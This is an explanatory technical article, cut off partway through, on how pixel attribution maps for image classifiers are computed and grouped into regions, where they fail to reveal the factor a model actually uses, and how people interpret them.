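# Grouping pixel attributions into meaningful regions, and when attribution maps miss the factor a model uses

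## What is an attribution map, and what is a ground-truth factor?

An attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, is a picture that shows how much each pixel of an input image contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. Researchers and engineers use these maps to find out what an image classifier relies on, such as whether a network that recognises cars responds to the car body or to the highway behind it. Because a map consists of thousands of separate scores, a person or an algorithm has to group them into named regions and then infer which property of a region affected the model's output. A factor is a property of this kind that varies across the data, such as an object's colour, shape, size or position. A ground-truth factor is one that researchers know drives the output without relying on the explanation being tested, for instance because they changed the factor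 and measured the effect.

Let f be a trained model and x = (x_1, …, x_D) an input of D numbers, called input variables. If the model distinguishes several classes, f(x) is the score of one of them. An attribution method takes f and x and returns a vector e = (e_1, …, e_D), where e_i is the attribution of x_i, meaning its contribution to f(x). Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) use this notation for images, time series and tables in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*.

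The running example is a classifier of coloured objects. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built a suitable dataset by adding colour to dSprites, an existing collection of synthetic images. Each image shows one simple shape, such as a square or an ellipse, in white, red, green or blue on a black background. It has 64 by 64 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so D = 12,288 and the attribution vector also has 12,288 entries. A map with one score per pixel has to combine the three entries for each pixel.

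### How the common methods compute attributions

The simplest attribution is the gradient:

e_i = ∂f(x)/∂x_i

The gradient's entry for x_i is the rate at which the output changes when x_i changes slightly and every other variable stays fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified using the gradient by a linear approximation: near the given image, f(x) is roughly w·x + b, where w is the gradient. For colour images, they kept the largest absolute value across each pixel's three channels, so the map doesn't show which colour channel mattered or whether raising its value would raise the score.

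A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of x, and it vanishes wherever f is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only thing that lifted the output above 0. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information, often a black image, and accumulates the gradients along the straight line from x′ to x:

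e_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

With a baseline of 0, x now gets an attribution of 1 for the flat function. In general, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. The 2017 paper also claimed that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies a short list of axioms. Other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of attribution methods.

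Attributions depend on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, gives the example of f = x_1 · x_2 at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each variable gets half the attribution. With the baseline (1, 0), x_2 gets all of it, because only x_2 differs between the baseline and the input. For the coloured objects, a black baseline makes x_i − x′_i zero at every background pixel and in the green and blue channels of a pure red square, so these variables get zero attribution however the network uses them.

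Leave-one-out removal needs no derivatives. One alters a set S_j of input variables, which may be a single pixel or a whole region, and records how far the output drops:

e_j = f(x) − f(x∖S_j)

Here x∖S_j is the altered input. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of an image in this way and recorded the classifier's output. The user has to choose whether to remove pixels by painting them black, blurring them, or filling in a plausible background. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 explanation methods as different combinations of three choices: how to remove variables, which model behaviour to analyse, and how to summarise each variable's influence.

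Removing one thing at a time can miss shared effects. If either of two pixels suffices for a high score, deleting one of them changes nothing, and both receive zero. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, avoids this by adding the variables one after another in every possible order:

e_i = (1/D!) · Σ ( v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B) )

The sum runs over all D! orders, B is the set of variables that come before i in a given order, and v(B) is the output when only the variables in B are known. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, a family of methods that approximate this value. They proved that, among explanations that assign one additive number to each variable, only the Shapley value meets three conditions: the attributions sum to the output, absent variables receive zero attribution, and if a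 variable's contribution grows from one model to another, its attribution does not fall.

That proof takes v as given, but most networks cannot run with some of their inputs missing, so v needs a rule for filling them in. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out that different rules give different Shapley values for the same model. An exact calculation also needs v for 2^D subsets, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 variables. Software therefore samples subsets or treats each of a few dozen superpixels (small patches of similar adjacent pixels) as one variable. The LIME method also uses superpixels.

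The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients can disagree without either being wrong. For the function min(x_1, x_2), with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change in output to x_1, the smaller value, while the Shapley value assigns half to each variable. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

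Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through the network, a stack of layers of simple units joined by weighted connections. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output f(x) as the total relevance and divide the relevance R_k of each unit k among the units that feed it:

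R_i←k = R_k · a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk

In this rule, a_i is the activation of unit i and w_ik is the weight of its connection to unit k. The relevance of unit i is the sum of the shares it receives from all the units it feeds. Total relevance is the same in every layer, so the attributions of the input variables add up to f(x), with positive values as evidence for the class and negative values as evidence against it. The rule needs an adjustment when the denominator is close to zero. Bach and colleagues define the method by its conservation constraints, which several rules can satisfy while giving different results.

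Grad-CAM stops before it reaches the pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, whose layers hold stacks of grids called feature maps. Each grid A^k records how strongly one learned pattern occurs at each location. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight every grid in the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score over its Z locations, and add the grids up:

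α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂f/∂A^k_ij

map = ReLU( Σ_k α_k A^k )

The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, so the map keeps only evidence in favour of the class. For the VGG and AlexNet networks, the map is a 14 by 14 grid of numbers, which software enlarges to the size of the image. Each location has a single number, not separate ones for red, green and blue.

### Factors and the pixels that carry them

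All six formulas are about pixels or locations. Colour, shape and size enter through a different function, the generator g, which turns a list of factors z = (z_1, …, z_K) into an image:

x = g(z)

For the coloured objects, z contains shape, size, orientation, horizontal position, vertical position and colour. With synthetic images, g is a drawing program and the researcher can set each factor at will, but nobody has such a function for photographs. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) describes Shapes3D, a set of rendered scenes with six factors: floor hue, wall hue, object hue, scale, shape and orientation. The set contains exactly one image for each combination of their values, 480,000 in total.

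Even where g is known, the list of factors is partly a matter of choice. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) gives the example of images that can be described by shape, colour and position, or equally well by shape, hue, saturation, horizontal position and vertical position. Terminology also varies. *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications* (2022) calls the property itself, such as orientation, a "generating factor", and uses "ground truth factor" for its numerical value in a given image, such as an angle. Both terms describe how an image was produced, whether or not a classifier uses the property.

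A single factor usually affects many pixels. Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, analyse an object on a black background and measure the effect of factor z_k by ‖∂g/∂z_k‖, the distance the image moves per unit change of the factor. A change of hue alters every pixel of the object, and its effect grows in proportion to the object's size s, while a change of size alters only a thin band at the edge, and its effect grows with √s. For example, recolouring a 20 by 20 square changes 400 pixels, and enlarging it by one pixel on every side changes 84. For a 40 by 40 square, the counts are 1,600 and 164. The generator therefore determines the area a factor covers, and that area does not measure how strongly a classifier responds to the factor.

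Conversely, a single pixel carries many factors. For an object of uniform colour on black, the value of pixel p is a product:

x_p = m_p(shape, size, orientation, position) · ρ(colour)

The mask m_p is 1 inside the object and 0 outside it, and ρ is a triple of red, green and blue values. A pixel is red both because the object is red and because the object extends that far. Painting the object black removes its colour, shape and size in one step.

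For a factor that varies smoothly, such as hue, the chain rule of calculus connects the two levels:

∂f/∂z_k = Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i) · (∂g_i/∂z_k)

The left side is the model's sensitivity to the factor. On the right, ∂f/∂x_i is the gradient attribution of an input variable, with its sign and colour channel kept, and ∂g_i/∂z_k is the rate at which that variable changes with the factor. An attribution map contains at most the gradients ∂f/∂x_i. When two factors occupy the same pixels, the model's sensitivities to them combine the same gradients with different weights ∂g_i/∂z_k, which come from the generator and are not in the map.

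Other kinds of explanation refer to properties more directly. A concept explanation describes an output using a property that the network represents internally, such as stripes, rather than individual pixels. A counterfactual is an altered version of an input that shows what would have to differ for the model's output to change.

### Two meanings of ground truth

"Ground truth" can mean either the factors in the data that determine the correct label or the factors or regions that change a trained model's output. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues draw this distinction and judge explanations by the model's behaviour, even where the model depends on an accidental correlation. Most frameworks for testing explanation methods do the same.

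The two can differ because training rewards correct labels, however the model arrives at them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), describes a task as the factor that matters to the people who set it. If cars mostly appear on highways in the training images, a network can score well by recognising highways.

Scimeca and colleagues tested this possibility with the coloured objects. In their training images, each class had its own colour, shape and size, so any one of these factors was enough to predict the label perfectly. In the test images, the factors no longer varied together. If small objects belonged to class 1, triangles to class 2 and blue objects to class 3, a network that goes by size would put a small blue triangle in class 1, one that goes by shape would put it in class 2, and one that goes by colour would put it in class 3, so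 the answer shows which factor the network uses. The team trained three types of network, ten times each from different random starting points. All three types followed colour in nearly 100% of cases. For two of them, accuracy on every other factor fell to 33.3%, chance level for three classes, while the third, a convolutional network called ResNet20, also picked up some size, shape and orientation. When the team left colour out of the set of predictive factors, the networks followed size instead.

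Colour, shape and size predict the label equally well in the training data, but the networks weighted them very unequally. A designer who wanted a shape classifier would have ended up with a colour classifier, and could not have discovered this from its perfect accuracy on images like those in training. An explanation of that network must identify colour to be correct. Identifying shape instead would be wrong, even though shape also predicts the label.

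The same split appears in tabular data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) traces it to how the Shapley value handles absent variables. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. One version of the Shapley value fills in absent variables independently of the known ones, and it gave body mass index an attribution of exactly zero. Another version fills them in according to the correlations in the data, and it gave body mass index a positive share of the importance because body mass index is correlated with variables the model uses.

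The two versions suit different purposes. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the version that accounts for correlations recovered more of the 40. For a model of loan defaults, they reset each applicant's highest-ranked variables to average values, and the predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from the version that ignores correlations. They recommend attributions that are true to the model in most cases where people want to explain the model itself. Such attributions require access to the model. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates attributions from data and predictions alone, so its attributions can only be true to the data.

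Ground truth about a model can be measured even when the model performs poorly. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested explanations of a time-series classifier whose F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, was only 0.63. They could still alter each component of the input and measure how the output changed. Those measurements are the standard for judging explanations of the classifier, even where its predictions are wrong.

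## Why is the score of a single pixel hard to interpret?

A pixel's attribution is a single number, and models that work in very different ways can produce the same number. The number is hard to interpret partly because a model's response to one pixel often depends on the others, and partly because attribution methods have to compare the image with other inputs, such as a black image or a copy with parts removed.

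### Redundant pixels

Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of 100 object pixels is on, and 0 if all of them are off. In an image where all 100 are on, switching off any one pixel leaves the output at 1, so leave-one-out removal gives every pixel an attribution of 0. Switching off all 100 lowers the output by 1. The single-pixel scores therefore add up to 0, even though the object completely determines the output.

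The Shapley value divides the credit. When the pixels join one after another, only the first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other 99 add nothing. Each pixel comes first in one hundredth of all orders, so each gets 0.01. These scores add up to 1, which is correct for the group. But two other models, in which the pixels work together quite differently, have the same Shapley values:

| How the 100 pixels produce the output | Shapley value of each pixel | Drop after removing 1 pixel | Drop after removing 50 | Drop after removing all 100 |
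|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one pixel is enough | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each pixel adds 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All pixels are necessary | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case of the coloured objects is similar to the model in which any one pixel is enough. A network that relies on colour can detect red from any part of a 20 by 20 square, so it still has 399 red pixels to use when one is removed. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, note that removing individual pixels is unlikely to change a prediction meaningfully, and that people commonly score groups of pixels instead.

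Redundancy is often only partial. *TempShap* (2026), a paper on time-series forecasting, includes a test with eight variables, of which two are equally noisy copies of the signal that drives the target and six are noise. Leave-one-out removal assigned the two copies only about half of their joint value, because each can substitute for the other, while a Shapley-based score assigned them nearly all of it. When the planted correlation was only 0.20, the two methods gave indistinguishable results.

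*MinShap* (2026) points out that a variable can have a positive Shapley value even if it adds nothing once the model has all the others, and proposes using the variable's smallest contribution instead of the average. In the 100-pixel example, the smallest contribution is 0 for every pixel. This correctly shows that the model can do without any single pixel, but it doesn't show that the model needs the group.

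### Saturation and distant inputs

A smooth version of the same model makes it possible to compare gradients. Let each x_i run from 0 (off) to 1 (on), and let

f(x) = 1 − (1 − x_1)(1 − x_2) … (1 − x_100)

With all pixels at 1, the output is saturated and every pixel's gradient is zero, because changing one pixel leaves the other 99 factors at zero. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline brightens all the pixels together, from 0 to 1. At brightness α, each derivative is (1 − α)^99, and the integral gives every pixel 0.01, the same as its Shapley value. However, 95% of that integral comes from α below 0.03, so a pixel's score in a bright image reflects almost entirely how the model responds to nearly black images.

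*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) showed that this dependence can make the scores misleading. Its example uses images of two pixels, x_1 and x_2, with values from 0 to 255. The output is 1 at the point (127, 127). At the other points of a 20 by 20 grid, it is a random number between 0 and 0.5, and smooth interpolation fills the gaps. Any small change in either pixel makes the output drop sharply, so both pixels matter equally near the peak.

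The gradient at a peak is zero, so the gradient method gives both pixels zero. So does its common variant, which multiplies the gradient by the pixel value. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline follows the diagonal from (0, 0) to (127, 127):

e_1 = 127 · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_1 (127α, 127α) dα

The formula for e_2 has ∂f/∂x_2 instead. Just before the peak, raising either pixel raises the output, so both receive positive credit. Earlier on the path, the random numbers determine the slopes. If the output falls there as x_1 rises, the negative contributions can cancel what x_1 gains near the peak. Kapishnikov and colleagues found surfaces on which one of the two pixels received zero credit. Only the division between the pixels is unstable, because by completeness their sum is always f(127, 127) − f(0, 0), which is 1 if the output at the black baseline is 0.

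The surface consists of random numbers, not a trained network's outputs, so the test proves that the failure can happen but not how often. Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that similar differences could arise between real networks with different starting weights or learning rates, and that a good attribution should not depend on a network's behaviour so far from the image. This requirement is hard to meet fully, because any comparison with an absent pixel relies on the model's output for some distant input. Their own criterion counts a pixel as important if setting it to 0 changes the output, and 0 is also far from 127.

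### The colour of the baseline

The choice of baseline x′ causes a more predictable error. Integrated Gradients multiplies each average gradient by x_i − x′_i, so with a black baseline, the black background of the coloured objects got a score of exactly zero. A black object gets zero for the same reason. Kapishnikov and colleagues showed this with a photograph of a black beetle, where the map missed the centre of the beetle and marked bright pixels in the background.

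Their remedy is to use a black and a white baseline together. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the distance from black is x_i and the distance from white is 1 − x_i. The two distances always add up to 1, so a pixel of any brightness can receive attribution. On the beetle photograph, both bright and dark pixels then received attribution.

Averaging attributions from a black and a white baseline still does not treat all pixels equally. Let A_i be the average gradient along the path from black and B_i the average along the path from white. The two attributions are x_i · A_i and (x_i − 1) · B_i. A black pixel gets its score only from the path that starts at white, and a white pixel only from the path that starts at black, so the map scores different pixels against different references. For pixels between black and white, x_i is positive and x_i − 1 is negative, so the two attributions can also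 cancel. For a linear model, A_i and B_i both equal the weight w_i, and the average of the two attributions is w_i · (x_i − ½). A mid-grey pixel then gets zero, just as it would with a single grey baseline. In a nonlinear network, A_i and B_i usually differ, so grey pixels can receive credit but are not guaranteed to.

Random baselines are the main alternative. Kapishnikov and colleagues compared baselines by blurring an image, restoring the pixels with the highest attributions, and recording how quickly the class score recovered. On a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the black baseline scored 0.515, black and white together scored 0.575, and four random baselines scored 0.623, compared with 0.445 for a random ranking of pixels. On a second network, black and white together did slightly better than random baselines, 0.601 against 0.595. Kapishnikov and colleagues preferred black and white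 because a map from random baselines changes with every run.

More recent evidence supports averaging attributions across random baselines. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, tested 15 methods on three image datasets with a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and combines information across them. In one test, they removed random sets of pixels and measured how well the summed attributions of each set correlated with the drop in output. The correlation averaged 0.02 for Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and 0.21 when they averaged the results from 16 baselines of random noise. The noise baselines also came first on six of the other eight measures, and they matched or beat more elaborate methods that use an image-generating network to choose the baseline and the path.

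The correlation of 0.21 was the best in the comparison, but it is still low. The noise baselines average to mid-grey, so the linear model above would still give a grey pixel a score of zero on average. Noise baselines prevent every pixel of one colour from automatically scoring zero in a single run, but they do not provide a neutral definition of "absent".

### Noise and outlines

Raw gradients don't depend on a baseline, but a map of them still often looks like scattered dots. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) traces this to sharp local fluctuations in the gradient. In networks built from ReLU units, a change to the image too small for a person to see can greatly alter the gradient without changing the predicted class. It is unclear whether the dots reflect something real in the model or only the limits of the method.

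SmoothGrad, a common remedy, makes about 50 copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and averages their attribution maps. The noise typically has a standard deviation of 5% to 20% of the range of pixel values. The averaged map is easier to read, but it describes the model's behaviour on the noisy copies rather than on the original image.

Vision transformers have an additional source of noise. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) writes each layer as F(X) = L(X)X + B, where B is a constant and L(X) is a set of weights that depends on the input X. In an attention layer, these weights determine how much each patch takes from every other patch. The layer's derivative has one part that comes from the weights themselves and another that comes from how the weights change with the input.

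The second part can be much larger than the first. Suppose a layer with a single input multiplies x by a(x) = 1 + 0.01 sin(1000x). The multiplier stays within 1% of 1, so the output is almost exactly x. The derivative is a(x) + x · a′(x), and since a′(x) = 10 cos(1000x), it swings between about −9 and 11 near x = 1. A gradient map of this layer would show large positive and negative scores even though the layer barely changes its input.

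Wróbel and colleagues discard the second part and average the first over slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image, which also suppresses grid patterns caused by the patches. On one transformer, DeiT-III, the highest score fell inside the object 66% of the time with their method, compared with 32% for Integrated Gradients and 54% for the best rival. The resulting map is cleaner but less complete, because it omits how a small change in a pixel would redirect the network's attention.

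Attribution methods behave differently enough across network types to limit how far older results apply. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight networks. On a ResNet-50, the highest-scoring pixel of an Integrated Gradients map fell inside the box around the object in 92% of images. On four transformers the figure was between 62% and 66%, hardly better than the 61% for a random point, although on three other transformer-based networks it was about 90%. Plain gradient maps also became less stable on most transformers. For ViT-B/16, the standard model, the measure of how much a map changes when the image changes slightly rose from 0.77 to 2.69. The networks differed in size as well as design, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. A high-scoring pixel outside the box isn't necessarily an error, since a classifier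 may use the background.

A map can also be tidy and stable without isolating the evidence for the selected class. Kapishnikov and colleagues computed gradients for the class "cat" on a photograph of a cat and a dog, and the map outlined both animals. They concluded in 2019 that gradients act as edge detectors regardless of the selected class. The network's class probabilities add up to 1, so evidence for "dog" lowers the probability of "cat", and the dog's pixels have non-zero gradients too. A map of absolute values, like the one Simonyan and colleagues used, does not distinguish evidence against a class from evidence for it.

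That conclusion was too broad. Kavak and Wachinger measured how similar a map for the correct class is to a map for a random other class, where 1 means that the two are identical. They computed the maps from the class scores before softmax. On ResNet-50, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, two older methods that alter the backward pass through ReLU units, scored 0.9999 and 0.98, so their maps hardly depend on the class. Plain gradients scored 0.56 with absolute values and 0.48 with signs, and the averaged noise baselines scored 0.40. Yet the two older methods placed their highest score on the object in 78% and 84% of images. A map that outlines the object can therefore look like a good explanation even when it would be nearly the same for any class.

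### Removed pixels and unfamiliar images

Methods that remove pixels avoid gradients, but they have to run the model on altered images, and a pixel painted black is still part of the input. In the coloured-object images, the background is black, so blacking out one corner of a square produces a notched shape that never occurs in training. In photographs, scattered black patches form a striking pattern of their own.

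In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random patches of 16 by 16 pixels and found that a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted classes such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton". Once a quarter of an image was black, the predictions were largely unrelated to its content. The predictions also changed quickly when they removed the least relevant patches first. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

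When an attribution method blacks out parts of an image, its scores partly measure the model's reaction to the black patches. LIME switches regions off in random combinations and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight different fill colours, and the top regions for any two colours agreed hardly more than random choices would. When they removed the regions LIME ranked highest, the ResNet's prediction changed no faster than it did with a random ranking.

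The Shapley value relies especially heavily on images with many missing pixels. It averages the effect of adding a pixel over all the orders in which pixels could be added. In a random order, the number of pixels already present is equally likely to be small or large, so about half of the terms in the average come from images with more than half of their pixels missing.

Jain and colleagues found that vision transformers can avoid this problem. These networks take a set of patches as input, so patches can be left out instead of painted over. As patches were left out, the transformer kept its predictions for much longer, and its errors stayed related to the original class. Training the ResNet on images with half of their patches blacked out also reduced the bias, but this produces a different network from the one that needed explaining.

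Filling in pixels still causes this problem in newer models. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a vision transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When the researchers blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Masking moved predictions towards "healthy" across the dataset, even when they spared the central patches most likely to contain a tumour. A removal method would treat the irrelevant parts as evidence for a tumour, because removing them lowers the tumour score.

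To measure the bias, Sridhar and colleagues compare how often the model predicts each class before and after random removal:

bias = Σ_c q_c · log(q_c / p_c)

Here p_c is the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q_c is the share after removal. If a model classifies half of the intact scans and 90% of the masked ones as healthy, the bias is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. The bias is 0 if the shares stay the same, so it misses errors that balance out, such as equal numbers of scans switching in each direction.

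The experiments covered three sets of medical images, two sets of medical exam questions with the language model Llama 3.1, and three sets of tabular data with the decision-tree program XGBoost. Filling the gaps with average values gave inconsistent results. Built-in support for missing inputs did not reliably remove the bias either, and it made XGBoost's bias worse on two of the tabular datasets.

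Their correction leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its class scores z to Wz + b. They choose W and b so that the adjusted prediction for a masked input matches the original prediction for the intact one. This often reduced the bias more than retraining or redesigning the model did. On the brain scans, the parts that LIME and SHAP ranked highest also preserved more of the model's original confidence on their own. The attributions then describe the corrected model. Because the correction is fitted to match the original prediction even where the masking has hidden the tumour itself, it could also understate the effect of removing real evidence.

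### Why sums over regions are steadier

In the two-pixel test, the random surface affected how credit was divided between the pixels but not their sum. The same holds for larger groups. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) defines a group's attribution as the sum of its members' attributions, which preserves the total if every variable belongs to exactly one group. An error that only moves credit from one pixel to its neighbour does not change a region's attribution if the region contains both.

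Summing scores over a region also reduces random error relative to the signal. If each of n pixels has the same true score plus an independent error, the sum of the true scores grows in proportion to n, while the summed error typically grows only in proportion to √n. For a square of 400 pixels, the relative error of the sum is therefore 20 times smaller than that of one pixel. Errors with a common cause, such as a transformer's patch grid or a baseline of the same colour as the object, do not cancel in this way.

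Lin and colleagues derived a related guarantee for methods that remove whole regions. For leave-one-out removal and the Shapley value with a fixed baseline, they proved that

‖e(x) − e(y)‖ ≤ 2√d · L · ‖x − y‖

where x and y are two images, d is the number of units that receive a score, and L limits how fast the model's output can change. With regions as the units, the number of regions replaces d. For an image of 64 by 64 pixels, 2√d is 128, and for 25 regions it is 10. The bound describes the worst case, and the actual changes are often much smaller. Correlated variables cause trouble of a different kind, and *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a lower limit on the error of certain explanations that score them one by one.

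Summing scores over a region can also separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. In the photograph of the cat and the dog, both animals contained pixels with positive and negative Integrated Gradients scores for "cat", but the total was positive inside the box around the cat and negative inside the box around the dog. Kapishnikov and colleagues built their region-based method, XRAI, on this observation. However, positive and negative scores cancel, so a region with strong evidence in both directions can have a total near zero and look irrelevant.

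Adding up pixel scores does not fix every method. In the 100-pixel example, the leave-one-out scores add up to 0, because the output drops by 1 only when all the pixels are removed together. The Shapley values do add up to 1, but a region's score depends on whether one sums its pixels' values or treats each region as a single unit. Suppose a boundary divides the object into one region of 99 pixels and another of a single pixel. Summing gives the regions 0.99 and 0.01. Treating each region as a unit gives both 0.5, because either is enough to produce the output. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses the same calculation for two identical models and also gives both credit, although either could replace the other.

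## How do people turn highlighted pixels into named regions?

People who read an attribution map group its pixels by eye. They see a bright patch, match it to a part of the object, name the part, apply the name to other images, and infer that the model uses whatever the name refers to. All of this can happen within a few sentences. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) examines a small network that tells handwritten 4s from 9s. In the map for a correctly classified 4, the brightest pixels lay along the digit's vertical stem and horizontal cross-bar. The paper takes this as confirmation that the network has learned a meaningful feature detector and bases its decisions on the right parts of the image.

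The map contains only a score for each pixel. The viewer grouped the pixels, named the groups "stem" and "cross-bar", and drew the conclusion about the 4. That conclusion may be right, but a network with no detector for bars could also give the cross-bar's pixels high scores if it responds to the amount of ink in the middle of the image. Most experiments on reading maps cover only one or two of these steps, so the full sequence is pieced together from separate findings.

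### Seeing a patch

Gestalt psychology, which dates from the 1910s, studies how people organise what they see into wholes. *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI* (2025) cites experiments showing that people group elements that are connected, continue one another, enclose a space or form a symmetrical figure. None of these cues proved essential, and some combinations give a stronger impression of an object than others. Once people perceive a whole, they also fill in its missing parts, according to *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020). *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) notes that viewers search charts faster when marks of the same colour lie together.

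These findings suggest that a viewer will merge nearby bright pixels into one patch and mentally fill any gaps in it. This is an inference, because the findings concern human vision and charts in general, not heatmaps laid over photographs.

The most direct evidence of grouping comes from text, with words in place of pixels and phrases in place of regions. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) showed 100 people sentences from Wikipedia in which the intensity of each word's colour showed its attribution. Participants rated how important one word was to the model on a scale from 1 to 7. If people read each score separately, the colour of "New" should not affect their rating of "York".

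In the first experiment, which used random scores, viewers rated a moderately coloured word higher when the word to its left was more intensely coloured and the two formed a phrase. They rated it lower when the more intensely coloured neighbour was not part of the same phrase.

The direction of the effect is less certain than its existence. Three of the four neighbour effects in the first experiment were statistically significant, two of them narrowly (p = 0.038 and 0.049). In a second experiment with real SHAP scores, the effect within phrases came from the word on the right, and it raised some ratings and lowered others. Jacovi and colleagues describe their result as proof that the effect exists for English text with coloured words.

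For images, the closest evidence is about how people match a patch to an object they already know. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) showed 90 people photographs with one object outlined. Each person saw Grad-CAM maps in one of three designs: heatmaps, contour lines, or binary masks, which show all pixels above a threshold and hide the rest. For each photograph, participants saw nine versions of the same map with different display settings and selected every version that captured the object.

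Participants accepted an average of 3.6 of the nine versions when the map spread beyond the object, and 2.4 when it covered only part of the object. Zhao and colleagues measured overlap as the area shared by the map's bright region and the object, divided by the total area the two cover. For each 0.1 increase in overlap, participants accepted about 0.8 more versions of a heatmap or contour map, but about 0.4 more versions of a mask.

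Responses to a photograph of a polar bear may help explain this difference. The attribution map was bright on the upper and lower body and darker at the waist. One participant accepted six of the nine heatmaps, while another, who saw the same attributions as masks, accepted three of the nine. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the first person ignored the dim surroundings and overlooked the dark waist, whereas the second saw two disconnected pieces. Because the outline was already on the photograph, the experiment does not show whether viewers would have found the bear's body in the map without it.

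The size of a coloured area can also affect how important it looks. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, collected 7,500 ratings from 50 people, using coloured words with random scores. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, even after the analysis accounted for colour intensity. Longer words have larger coloured boxes, and the effect of word length disappeared when the researchers displayed scores as bar charts instead. A large, faint region of an image might also look more important than its score warrants, though the experiment covered only text.

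Participants also judged colours relative to one another. A word's rating fell when other words in the sentence had higher scores, even when its own score was the same. One person gave "Best", in light pink, a 2 out of 7 because other words were a deeper red. This effect recurred in a later study with Integrated Gradients scores but not in a study with German sentences. The effect of word length appeared in all three studies.

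### Assigning the patch to a part

A bright patch rarely follows the outline of a part, so the viewer has to decide what it covers. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues tested how well people can do this when they see only the patch. They took 60 photographs of lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields, and blacked out all but 5% of each.

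They chose the visible 5% in four ways. Two came from people, who had either looked at the relevant areas while a camera tracked their eyes or drawn an outline around them. The other two came from Grad-CAM and the region-based method XRAI, applied to a ResNet-152 that classifies scenes. In the second experiment, 24 new participants read a label and then decided whether the visible piece matched it. Wrong labels always came from the most similar class, such as "windmill" for a piece of a lighthouse, so guessing would produce 50% errors. The error rates were:

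| Source of the visible 5% | Lighthouses and windmills | Offices and dining rooms | Deserts and wheat fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Drawn outlines | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% |

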